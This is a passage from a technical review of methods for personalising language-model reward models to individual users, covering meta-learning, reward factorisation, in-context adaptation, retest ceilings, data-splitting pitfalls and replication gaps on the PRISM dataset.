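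Personas probably also give too much weight to their own descriptions. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators and language models judged which facts about a user were relevant to a request. The humans marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, and the language models marked 40–60%. The annotators were judging facts about strangers, but people seem to be similarly reserved about themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used notes about them and the other didn't. When the personal answers were written with ordinary instructions for using the notes, participants preferred them 38.7% of the time and the impersonal ones 41.9%. Automatic judges picked the personal answer substantially more often than the participants did. A language model playing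 a retired gardener would therefore probably reward mentions of gardening more often than a real retired gardener would.

People who fit similar descriptions can also have different preferences. *RobotEQ 3.0* compared all 45 pairs of its ten participants. People with similar levels of openness tended to make similar choices, but people with similar levels of extraversion tended to make less similar ones. Ten people are too few to establish which traits matter, but the result is a reason to be cautious about building a simulated population from lists of traits.

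### What to hold out

How researchers split the data determines what a test score measures. Suppose 100 managers each compare 20 pairs of drafts, ten about repairs and ten about rent, and each pair has a brief draft and a thorough one. On each subject, half the managers always choose the brief draft and half always choose the thorough one. A manager's choice on repairs doesn't predict her choice on rent. The model is a lookup table that stores what each manager in the training data picked on each subject.

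| Comparisons held out for testing | What the table can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all comparisons | The same manager's choices on the same subject | 100% |
| Everything from 20 of the managers | Nothing, so it guesses | 50% |
| Everything about rent | The same manager's choices on repairs | 50% |

The table doesn't help with Omar, who wasn't in the training data, or with Ruth when she faces a new kind of decision. A random split of the comparisons hides both failures. To test the model on unseen operators, researchers have to keep some people out of the training data entirely, then let the model adapt to a few support comparisons from each. They also have to hold out whole subjects to test it on new kinds of decisions.

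Rankings can also leak answers from training into the test. If Ruth ranks three drafts in the order A, B, C, a random split might put the pairs A–B and B–C in training and A–C in the test. The model could then infer A–C from the other two without learning anything about her taste in other drafts. All the pairs from one ranking, or one PRISM dialogue, should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

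Published studies vary a lot in how they separate training data from test data. Cai and colleagues put half the people in a "seen" group and half in an "unseen" group, and repeated everything over 20 random divisions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also split by participant, and for each split it derived a new list of grading criteria from the training participants' choices alone. By contrast, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, held out 5% of individual ratings and kept every person and every text in training. Their algorithms required this, so the results apply only to people and texts already seen in training. PersonalLLM tests 20 new people alongside the 100 from training, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports one accuracy for both groups together, which could hide lower accuracy for the new people.

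PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, so it is hard to separate their preferences from their topics. Kirk and colleagues found that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. A model could use someone's topics to guess their preferences, but that wouldn't help with property managers who all write about boilers. Topics don't fully explain the ratings, though. People who opened with essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated responses differently. Kirk and colleagues also sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics, so a researcher could hold out one topic at a time.

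### How often people agree with themselves

If Ruth picks one draft today and the other tomorrow, a model that doesn't know what changed can't predict both choices correctly. The limit that such inconsistency puts on accuracy is called the retest ceiling. Researchers estimate it by asking the same people to make the same comparison again.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Some of the mismatches may also be ties rather than reversals, since participants could choose "about the same".

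The most thorough retests concern moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants saw 60 comparisons per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to keep people from recognising the repeats. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least 300 comparisons.

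On three easy comparisons, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three comparisons that divided the participants, they gave it 86–88% of the time. All but five of the 52 participants changed an answer at least once.

These percentages are higher than a retest figure because they measure how often someone gives their usual answer. Someone who does so 86% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 76% of the time ($0.86^2 + 0.14^2$). The average retest figure across participants is higher, at roughly 80%, because some never wavered and others were close to 50–50.

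*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar amount of wavering among 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. They departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had some details in their favour.

People's inconsistent answers don't seem to come mainly from carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, and wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, call such wavering response noise, and distinguish it from preference noise, where the standards themselves vary from one answer to the next. If Ruth wavers only between drafts she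 likes about equally, a wrong prediction does her little harm, but if her standards shift, she may strongly dislike a draft she would have chosen the day before. The Bradley–Terry model accounts only for response noise.

There is some evidence that people's standards shift between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, compared with 89% for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule. Models of different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. The gap between 80% and 73% is surprisingly small, but the test understates it because models fitted to all sessions contain less random error than models fitted to one.

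### What 65% accuracy means

The best model in Cai and colleagues' tests gets about 65% on PRISM. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the highest score a model could reach depends on how their inconsistency is spread across comparisons, and isn't necessarily 80%.

If it is spread evenly, a person gives their usual answer to every comparison with the same probability $q$, and the chance of the same answer twice is

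$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.80$$

This gives $q = 0.89$, so a model that always predicts the usual answer would be right 89% of the time. The person's own earlier answer is a less accurate predictor because it may itself have been a slip. At the other extreme, if people are certain about 60% of the comparisons and flip a coin on the rest, they still repeat themselves 80% of the time, but no model can be right more than 80% of the time.

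| Where people waver | Best possible accuracy | What 65% accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all comparisons | 89% | The model identifies the person's usual answer 69% of the time |
| Only on 40% of comparisons, which are coin flips | 80% | The model is right on 75% of the comparisons that have a settled answer |

Any other pattern gives a ceiling between these two. A model with 65% accuracy is wrong 35% of the time, and people's inconsistency accounts for 11 to 20 of those 35 percentage points. A better model could avoid the other 15 to 24.

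So a model that matches the retest figure may still have room to improve. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% accuracy on comparisons with a strong preference, where people gave the same answer twice 73.9% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the accuracy ceiling there could be as high as 85%. This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, and a lasting change of preference between sessions will look like noise.

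The ceiling also differs from person to person. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in the 2025 kidney study, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

### Who is missing

PRISM's participants are more varied than most, but Kirk and colleagues note that they still skew White, Western and educated, and that all of them speak English. Most participants in *RobotEQ 3.0* have a Chinese cultural background.

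Cleaning the data removes more people. Cai and colleagues' filter excludes more than 200 of PRISM's 1,500 participants. The 2025 kidney study began with 1,410 people and analysed 404, after removing those who failed attention checks or completed too few sessions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments for quality, then trained its model on only the 291 that expressed a strong preference. These steps are reasonable, but the remaining data probably make people look more patient, consistent and decisive than a model's actual operators will be.

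Average results can hide harm to some people. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues drew groups of participants, let each group choose its favourite language model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the US sample, models chosen by groups of 100 white people suited the population as a whole better than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well.

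Being rare in a meta-learner's training data is a much smaller problem than being absent from it. Suppose 1% of the people in the data have weights of (0, 2), favouring thoroughness, and everyone else has (2, 0), favouring brevity. A new operator from the 1% picks the thorough draft. With exact Bayesian updating, the probability that she belongs to the rare group rises from 1% to 7%, then to 36% after a second such pick and 80% after a third. If her group had made up 30% of the data, one pick would have raised the probability to 76%. She therefore needs about two extra answers because her group is rare, but no number of answers would help Priya, whose preferences are absent from the data.

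Real models don't update this neatly, and predicting 1% of people well adds little to the average accuracy they may be trained for. Lowmanstone and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which people had rated texts. The more a person disagreed with everyone else, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference, so answering more questions may not be enough to fix the problem for an unusual person.

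But someone can disagree with everyone else because they have unusual tastes or because they answer carelessly, and researchers can't always tell which from these datasets. They can find out by asking the same questions again. If the person gives the same answers a week later and the model still predicts them wrongly, the errors come from the model.

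## Training a model whose weights adapt to each operator

One way to fit a reward model to a new operator is to change some of its weights. This works only if earlier training has found weights that a few comparisons are enough to adjust to the operator's preferences.

### Two loops

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method for this. It is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which means repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The method does this at two levels. Write $\theta$ for the starting weights that everyone shares, and $S_i$ and $Q_i$ for person $i$'s support and query sets. The inner loop takes a step from the shared start to fit the support set:

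$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; S_i)$$

The outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights predict the query set, and uses the result to improve the start:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L(\theta_i; Q_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, usually the Bradley–Terry loss for preferences, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer loop computes the loss at $\theta_i$ but updates $\theta$, so training moves $\theta$ towards starting points that adapt well.

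Omar's case is small enough to work by hand. His model has one weight for brevity and one for thoroughness, and it starts from the average of the three kinds of people described earlier, which is (1.2, 0.8). His support set is one comparison, in which he picked a thorough draft over a brief one. The chosen draft minus the rejected one is $d = (-1, 1)$, so the score gap is −0.4 and the model gave his choice a probability of 0.40. For the Bradley–Terry loss, a gradient step adds $\alpha(1-p)d$ to the weights, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. With $\alpha = 1$, that is

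$$(1.2,\ 0.8) + 0.60 \times (-1,\ 1) = (0.60,\ 1.40)$$

The gap is now 0.80, and the forecast probability that Omar will pick the next thorough draft is 0.69, close to the 0.68 that exact Bayesian updating gave after the same answer. The match depends on the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the forecast would have moved only to 0.43, and with $\alpha = 5$ it would have exceeded 0.99.

Suppose Omar's query set is one more comparison, in which he again picks the thorough draft. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. The gradient at the adapted weights would move each weight by 0.31 times $\beta$, towards thoroughness and away from brevity. But changing the starting weights also changes the inner step. If they had already favoured thoroughness, the model would have given Omar's first choice a higher probability and adapted less. Accounting for this reduces the multiplier of $\beta$ from 0.31 to 0.16.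 Finn and colleagues describe the calculation as a gradient through a gradient. It requires an extra pass of computation, and they also test a shortcut that omits it.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the starting weights move to about (1.184, 0.816). A manager who picks the brief draft twice would move each weight back by 0.012. Over many managers, the starting weights settle at values from which one step works reasonably well for both kinds of manager.

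### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues call their version Meta Reward Modeling. It scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a weighted sum of base reward functions, which everyone shares:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

The inner loop changes only the person's weights $w_i$. The outer loop changes both the shared starting weights and the base functions $\phi_k$, so training can also adjust the functions until a single step changes the predictions by a useful amount. The base functions take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, computes from the prompt and response.

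Cai and colleagues use only two base functions, because adding more didn't noticeably improve accuracy. Doubling both of a person's weights makes the model's predictions more confident but doesn't change which draft scores higher. The model's ranking of drafts for that person therefore depends on a single number, the relative weight of the two functions.

Training takes one inner step per person and processes two people at a time. A tenth of each person's training comparisons form the support set and the rest form the query set. People in PRISM supplied few dialogues, so training on that dataset adapts the model to each person using very few comparisons.

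The last ingredient gives extra weight to people the model predicts badly. After adaptation, the outer loop multiplies each person's query loss $L_i$ by

$$\sigma\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that separates the worst-predicted people in the batch from the rest, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the emphasis changes around it. The main experiments set the threshold to pick out the worse half and use $\gamma = 0.5$. If two managers have losses of 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold falls midway between them, their multipliers are 0.62 and 0.38.

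In tests with eight people per batch, concentrating on the worst tenth instead of the worst half lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served people. One likely reason is that a high loss can come from unusual taste or from inconsistent answers, and training harder on inconsistent answers mostly fits the model to noise.

### How much adaptation adds

The table gives Cai and colleagues' accuracy figures in percent, averaged over their 20 random divisions, for seen and unseen people combined. On Reddit TLDR, the models trained on 100 comparisons from each seen person.

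| Model | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (older version) with no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| One shared model trained on everyone's choices | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3 | 69.6 |

The headline gains are 0.9 points on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit TLDR, but about half of each comes from better embeddings. With the older embeddings, which most of the competing methods used, the gains are 0.5 and 1.0. These gains are probably not luck, since results on PRISM varied by only a few tenths of a point between divisions of the data. But the 20 divisions are reshuffles of the same people, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate studies.

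On PRISM, meta-learning added about half a point of accuracy, or one more correct prediction in every 200. Training on everyone's pooled choices improved on the untrained model by 4.9 points, about ten times as much. Nearly all of what the model learned from this dataset was therefore preferences that the people in it share.

People's inconsistency can't explain the small gain on PRISM, because it leaves room for another 15 to 24 points. Scarce feedback is a better explanation, since the gain doubles on Reddit TLDR, where each new person supplies 50 comparisons. The embeddings may also limit the gain. They come from a reward model trained on general preferences and may have lost much of what distinguishes one person from another. Barreto and colleagues' control experiment supports this explanation, as features learned from pooled choices were useless for personalisation.

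The model may also be adapting very little. Cai and colleagues run both loops with Adam, an optimiser whose first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. The inner learning rate on PRISM is 0.001. If Adam starts afresh for each person, one step leaves everyone's two weights within about 0.001 of the shared start. Unless the base functions produce very large scores, this would change predictions only for near-ties. Part of the gain could then come from a better shared start rather than from personalisation. But accuracy on unseen people rose as they supplied more examples, so some adaptation does seem to happen. Testing the shared start without adaptation would show how much, but Cai and colleagues didn't include this test in their ablations, which removed one component at a time.

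Those experiments used the older embeddings. For unseen people, the results were:

| Version | Everyone | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 |
| No extra emphasis on badly predicted people | 64.5 | 37.2 |
| One small neural network instead of weighted base functions | 63.8 | 37.2 |
| Weights trained separately for each person | 63.1 | 36.1 |

A single shared model gets 64.2% for unseen people, so the last two versions do worse than no personalisation. With this little data, adapting a whole network to each person does more harm than good, even if the network is small and starts from meta-learned weights.

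The figures for the worst-served tenth are below chance, but small test sets alone could produce them, as the earlier calculation for PRISM showed, because the same comparisons both select the worst-served people and measure how badly the model serves them. A fairer test would use half of each person's test comparisons to find the worst-served tenth and the other half to score them. If the model's accuracy for someone really were 38% over hundreds of comparisons, it would have learned the reverse of their taste. Flipping its predictions would then give 62%, so adaptation ought to be able to fix this error.

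The extra emphasis raised the worst tenth's accuracy by 0.7 points, less than the variation between divisions, so this gain is weak evidence that the emphasis helps the people it was designed for.

### What is shared and what is personal

Several related methods also combine shared functions with a few numbers specific to each operator. The methods differ in what those numbers can represent and in how they find the numbers for a new operator.

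*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the base functions and everyone's weights together, with no inner loop. For a new person, it freezes the functions and fits only the weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the model needs another base function that rewards length to represent a dislike of brevity, because it can't give brevity a weight of −1.

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allows negative weights. It first arranges the training data in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the main patterns in the table, and training starts from those. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs. A penalty on large weights also helped keep training stable.

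The table is useful only if many people have judged the same pairs, and PRISM's participants hadn't, because they wrote their own prompts. Language models therefore simulated PRISM participants until every prompt had 50 judgments, so the PRISM results are largely about simulated people.

They also tested base functions learned entirely from simulated people on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons so the system could learn their weights, then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o answer and a version of it rewritten for them. The volunteers picked the rewritten version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. So functions learned from simulated people can be useful to real people. But the study didn't include answers rewritten for a different volunteer, so some of the preference could be for changes that nearly everyone likes.

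*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with an ideal point, an older idea from psychology. Each person has a favourite position in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. This suits people who want a moderate amount of something. If a manager wants drafts of about 80 words, a weight on length can only favour longer or shorter drafts, but an ideal point at 80 words penalises drafts that are too long or too short.

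The model keeps the personal part small by representing each person's ideal point as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. In a simplified version with prototypes at 40 and 120 words, an even mixture gives 80. A manager who wants 200 words falls outside this range, so the model can place her no higher than 120. Someone who has given no answers gets an average of the ideal points of people seen in training. Bose and colleagues show that another version, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is mathematically a special case of their own weighted sum.

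### Keeping the uncertainty

All of these methods give each person one best estimate. After two comparisons, Omar's weights look just as definite as Ruth's after two hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep a measure of uncertainty as well. An encoder, a network trained on everyone's choices, turns each of a new person's comparisons into a bell curve over a shared space of preferences. The method multiplies these curves together to get one curve for the person:

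$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one comparison suggests position 1 with variance 0.25 and another suggests position 0 with variance 1, the result is position 0.8 with variance 0.2. Each base function has a bell curve of its own in the same space, and the closer it is to the person's curve, the more weight the function gets. The model then makes its forecast less confident when the heavily weighted functions disagree:

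$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \sigma_\Delta^2 / 8}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_\Delta$ is the weighted average of the score gaps from the base functions, and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is their weighted variance. Suppose a function with weight 0.75 scores the first draft 3 points higher than the second, and one with weight 0.25 scores it 1 point lower. The average gap is 2, which would normally give a forecast of 0.88. The variance is 3, which lowers the forecast to 0.79. The adjustment never changes which draft is favored, but it could help an assistant decide whether to act or ask.

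The formula for $\sigma_u^2$ shrinks the variance by the same amount whether or not the comparisons agree. If the second comparison had indicated position −5 instead of 0, the combined variance would still be 0.2. Contradictory answers can lower the model's confidence only indirectly, by placing the person between several base functions, which spreads out the weights.

Lee and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On PRISM, their personalised model's average mismatch was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for one shared model. On Reddit TLDR, the mismatch fell from 13.5 points to 7.6 when training used 100 comparisons per person, but with 150 it was slightly larger than the shared model's. They didn't compare calibration across the other personalised methods.

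The encoder computes a new person's weights in one forward pass, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. LoRe, PReF and PAL fit the weights by gradient descent, which takes 83 to 114 milliseconds. One person would not notice the difference, but it matters to a company that updates a million people's weights every night.

| Method | What everyone shares | What is personal | How a new operator gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
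| Meta Reward Modeling | Base functions and starting weights | Two weights | One or a few gradient steps from the start |
| LoRe | Base functions | Weights that add up to 1, none negative | Fitting with the functions frozen |
| PReF | Base functions | Weights, positive or negative | Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights |
| PAL | A map of responses and several prototypes | A mixture of prototypes | Fitting with the map and prototypes frozen |
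| Variational factorization | Base functions, their bell curves and an encoder | A bell curve, which determines the weights | One pass through the encoder |

### Results that don't replicate

Three of these papers tested methods on unseen people from PRISM, and each ranked its own method first.

| Study | One shared model | LoRe | PAL | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 (LoRe) |
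| Cai and colleagues, older embeddings | 64.2 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 64.9 (Meta Reward Modeling) |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 61.6 (variational factorization) |

Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable, partly because Lee and colleagues trained their own, smaller language model. It is more informative to compare each method with the shared model in the same row. LoRe is ten points ahead of the shared model in its own paper and slightly behind it in the other two. The basic design doesn't explain the difference, because Cai and colleagues used the same PRISM filter, even split between seen and unseen people, and number of random splits as the LoRe paper. The ten-point gain is best treated as unreplicated. The two later papers report gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points for their own methods, which also need independent replication.

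PReF also did badly in Lee and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, which should suit it because the simulated people fit the weighted-sum assumption exactly. With the most varied simulated people, PReF overfitted to the training group, correctly predicting 94.4% of choices for people seen in training but only 81.1% for new ones. A single model shared by everyone predicted about 90% for both groups.

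### When each learning problem is a task

Hejna and Sadigh's 2022 robotics work was the first to use model-agnostic meta-learning for preferences. It treated each task, rather than each person, as a small learning problem, and reached similar performance with about a twentieth of the comparisons on each new task. That figure excludes the comparisons used to train the model beforehand. A program labelled 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of ten earlier tasks, or 1.5 million in all. The method is worthwhile when labelling the old tasks takes no human effort but labelling the new one does.

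Whenever new answers arrived, the system reset the reward model to its meta-learned weights and adapted it to all the answers so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights. An email assistant could do the same by keeping Ruth's comparisons and recomputing her weights from the shared starting weights each time.

In the main study with human feedback, one expert taught simulated robots four tasks, using between 36 and 100 answers per task. Each task took between 22 minutes and about an hour, including the robot's practice time. PEBBLE, the earlier method with no prior tasks, never learned to close a window from this person's answers. It made some progress on closing a door, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into the door. Pre-training on other tasks had steered the new method towards grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pre-training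 held the reward model back.

Four people, all familiar with robot learning, then taught a simulated arm to reach a target with 48 answers each. The new method beat PEBBLE for all four. Performance held up as long as at least about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true goal. Someone at that level would repeat the same answer only 62.5% of the time, less often than people did in retest studies of preferences. The method might therefore tolerate ordinary inconsistency, although a test with four experts on one simple task can't establish that.

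Later robotics work pays more attention to differences between people. *CRED* (2026) learns separate reward weights for each of ten simulated people, on tasks such as carrying coffee across a table without spilling it on electronics. It learns these weights faster by designing better questions and better situations to ask about. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) considers how to serve a large group with a limited number of robot policies. Each person is assigned to one policy and labels individual clips of behaviour as good or bad.

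*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) points out that even an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A robot learns by trial and error, and some people's reward models give it very little guidance at first. Kim and Choi's system trains a robot for one person at a time and keeps every version. It starts each new round from the saved version that best suits the next person, and finally gives each person the version that their own reward model scores highest. With simulated people, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the strongest alternative, and much of the improvement was among people the usual methods had served badly. An email assistant can avoid the problem by writing several drafts and sending the one with the highest score, provided that at least one of them is good.

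### Where a few personal weights are enough

These methods suit a service with many operators who each give little feedback and whose tastes differ in ways similar to those in the training data. Storing two weights for each of a million operators takes about eight megabytes, and the service can reset or delete an operator's profile without retraining the model.

A short list of weights is also easy to inspect if the base functions have recognisable meanings. PReF showed GPT-4 the responses that each function scored highest and lowest and asked it to label the function. The labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits used to create the simulated people. With labels like these, Ruth could see that her largest weight is on brevity, and correct it. But training doesn't guarantee readable functions. Mixing the functions together and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate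 gives exactly the same predictions, so functions that each combine brevity and formality can fit the data just as well as functions that separate them.

The main drawback, as Priya's taste for warmth showed, is that the weights can express only what the shared functions already contain. The model can handle Ruth's exception for upset tenants if many managers in the training data make the same exception, because the base functions take the tenant's message as input along with the draft. One function can then learn the exception, and Ruth only needs a high weight on it. But suppose she also writes very formally to one tenant, who once took her to court. No base function covers that, so if she keeps picking formal drafts for him, adapting her weights will make the assistant a little more formal with everyone.

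## Training a model that reads the operator's past choices

Without any change to its weights, a language model could handle Ruth's preference for formal drafts to the tenant who took her to court. If its input includes her past choices along with the new message, those choices show that every formal draft she picked went to him, so no base function has to cover his case. This is in-context adaptation, and the model has to be trained to do it well.

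This method keeps the outer loop from the previous section but drops the inner loop. Each round of training puts a few of one person's comparisons in the model's input, has the model predict another of that person's choices, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. After training on enough people, the model should have learned a general way to predict choices from past comparisons. Its weights then stay fixed, and a new operator's comparisons change only the input. Researchers call this black-box meta-learning because the design doesn't specify how the model should use the examples.

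The history can go in as raw comparisons, as a list of numbers or as a written summary.

### Few-Shot Preference Optimization

Few-Shot Preference Optimization, or FSPO, is the method of Singh and colleagues, and it uses raw comparisons. The input contains a support set $S_i$ of four or eight labelled comparisons from person $i$, followed by a new question $x$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{S_i,(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, S_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, S_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, S_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, S_i)}$$

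Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training writes a given response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen earlier copy. So $h$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the response this person chose and away from the one they rejected. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target for $h$ is 5, which means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should be about 150 times what it was before training. The penalty is the same at 3 and 7, so raising $h$ past the target increases the penalty again. There is no separate reward model, and the trained model writes the personalised answers itself.

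In an optional step, the model writes a description of the person before it answers. Training rewards descriptions that are close to the true one, which is possible only because the people in training are simulated, so a true description exists.

The largest test used the 1,500 simulated people described earlier. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the base model, a small Llama model without this training, and judged which better suited the simulated person's description.

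| Model | Win rate against the base model (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model with the person's choices in its prompt | 63.2 |
| Preference training on everyone's choices, no history | 72.4 |
| FSPO, 1 past choice | 65.7 |
| FSPO, 2 past choices | 69.3 |
| FSPO, 4 past choices | 72.1 |
| FSPO, 8 past choices | 82.6 |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3 |
| Base model with the true description | 90.9 |

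Most of the improvement over the base model comes from preference training that ignores who the person is. That training alone wins 72.4% of the time, and FSPO needs more than four past choices to beat it. With the description step, FSPO does almost as well as it would with the true description. The test suits that step well, though, because GPT-4o judged the answers by the same description that the model had learned to reconstruct.

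Singh and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people, recruited through the research site Prolific and spread evenly across genders and continents. For each of nine questions, participants chose between two answers. For 11 more questions, they compared a personalised answer with one from a baseline model. They preferred the personalised answer 68.2% of the time against the base model, and 72.3% of the time against a model fine-tuned to imitate varied responses from the training data. The researchers kept the competing answers to about the same length, without special formatting, and with the same number of viewpoints. These controls rule out some simple explanations for the win rates, but make the study less like ordinary use.

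Neither baseline was a model that had been preference-trained without a history. In simulation, such a model beat the base model 72.4% of the time, so general improvements could account for the whole result with real people. The study shows that training on simulated people can produce answers that real people like, but it doesn't measure personalisation. Comparing each participant's answers with answers written for a different participant would have shown how much personalisation contributed.

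Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO reaches 82.8% accuracy on real data from PRISM, against 61.7% for an unpersonalised model. This is hard to reconcile with other methods' scores on PRISM, which are mostly between 50% and 66%. Even LoRe's unreplicated figure is only 71%. FSPO's score is also within the 80% to 89% range estimated earlier as the best possible. The paper's brief appendix on this experiment doesn't describe how Singh and colleagues divided the comparisons, so pairs from the same ranking may appear in both the input and the test. The figure is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

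### Compressing the history into numbers

An embedding condenses the history into a list of numbers before the model scores anything. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind for groups of people. It adds a separate transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to an existing language model. The transformer takes embeddings of a group's past preferences and predicts which new responses the group would prefer. Training on several groups lets it predict a new group's preferences from a few examples.

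*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this for individuals. An encoder turns a person's comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden vector, and the reward model takes that vector as input alongside the response. Unlike a handful of weights on base functions, the vector can affect the score in any way the network learns.

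The vector can also end up encoding only the kinds of people in the training data. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on simulated people, half of whom preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. Variational Preference Learning and a model that read the raw comparisons both predicted all the held-out choices correctly. The researchers then tested them on people who preferred birds or rabbits, giving the models new comparisons about those animals. The raw-comparison model's accuracy fell to 72.5% and Variational Preference Learning's to 45%, no better than guessing. Its encoder had learned only to tell people who preferred cats from people who preferred dogs.

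### Writing the history up

On the same birds-and-rabbits test, Nam and colleagues' own method, PLUS, scored 93.7%. It has one language model write a short summary $z$ of a person's history, and a reward model then scores new responses with the summary in its input. The summariser learns by trial and error, with the reward

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+ \mid z) - r(x, y^- \mid z)\big)$$

which is high when the summary helps the reward model predict the person's choice. The two models take turns to update, so the reward model keeps adjusting to the summaries and the summariser to the reward model. Nobody has to specify what a good summary contains. Before this training, one summary of a cat lover's history vaguely praised affectionate, playful pets. Afterwards, it said that the person wanted information about cats and not about dogs.

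On UF-P-2, the dataset with just two simulated people, PLUS reached 69.4%, against 58.1% for a shared model. Giving the reward model each person's type directly yielded 69.1%, so the summaries conveyed everything useful. Summaries from GPT-4o, a far stronger model that hadn't been trained with the reward model, yielded only 59.3%. However, when *Using Context Is Not Enough* re-ran PLUS on its own version of UF-P-2, the gain over a shared model was just two points. The shared model also scored eight points lower there, so the two test setups differed.

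The results are weaker with real people. On new PRISM conversations from people in the training data, PLUS scored 62.9% and a shared model scored 59.8%. Nam and colleagues report that all the personalised reward models did poorly for unseen people, whom a meta-learner is meant to help. The summaries did seem to help GPT-4o write for unseen people, and the responses it wrote with them won 72% of comparisons with its default answers. But a reward model given each person's survey answers judged those comparisons, and the people themselves never saw the responses.

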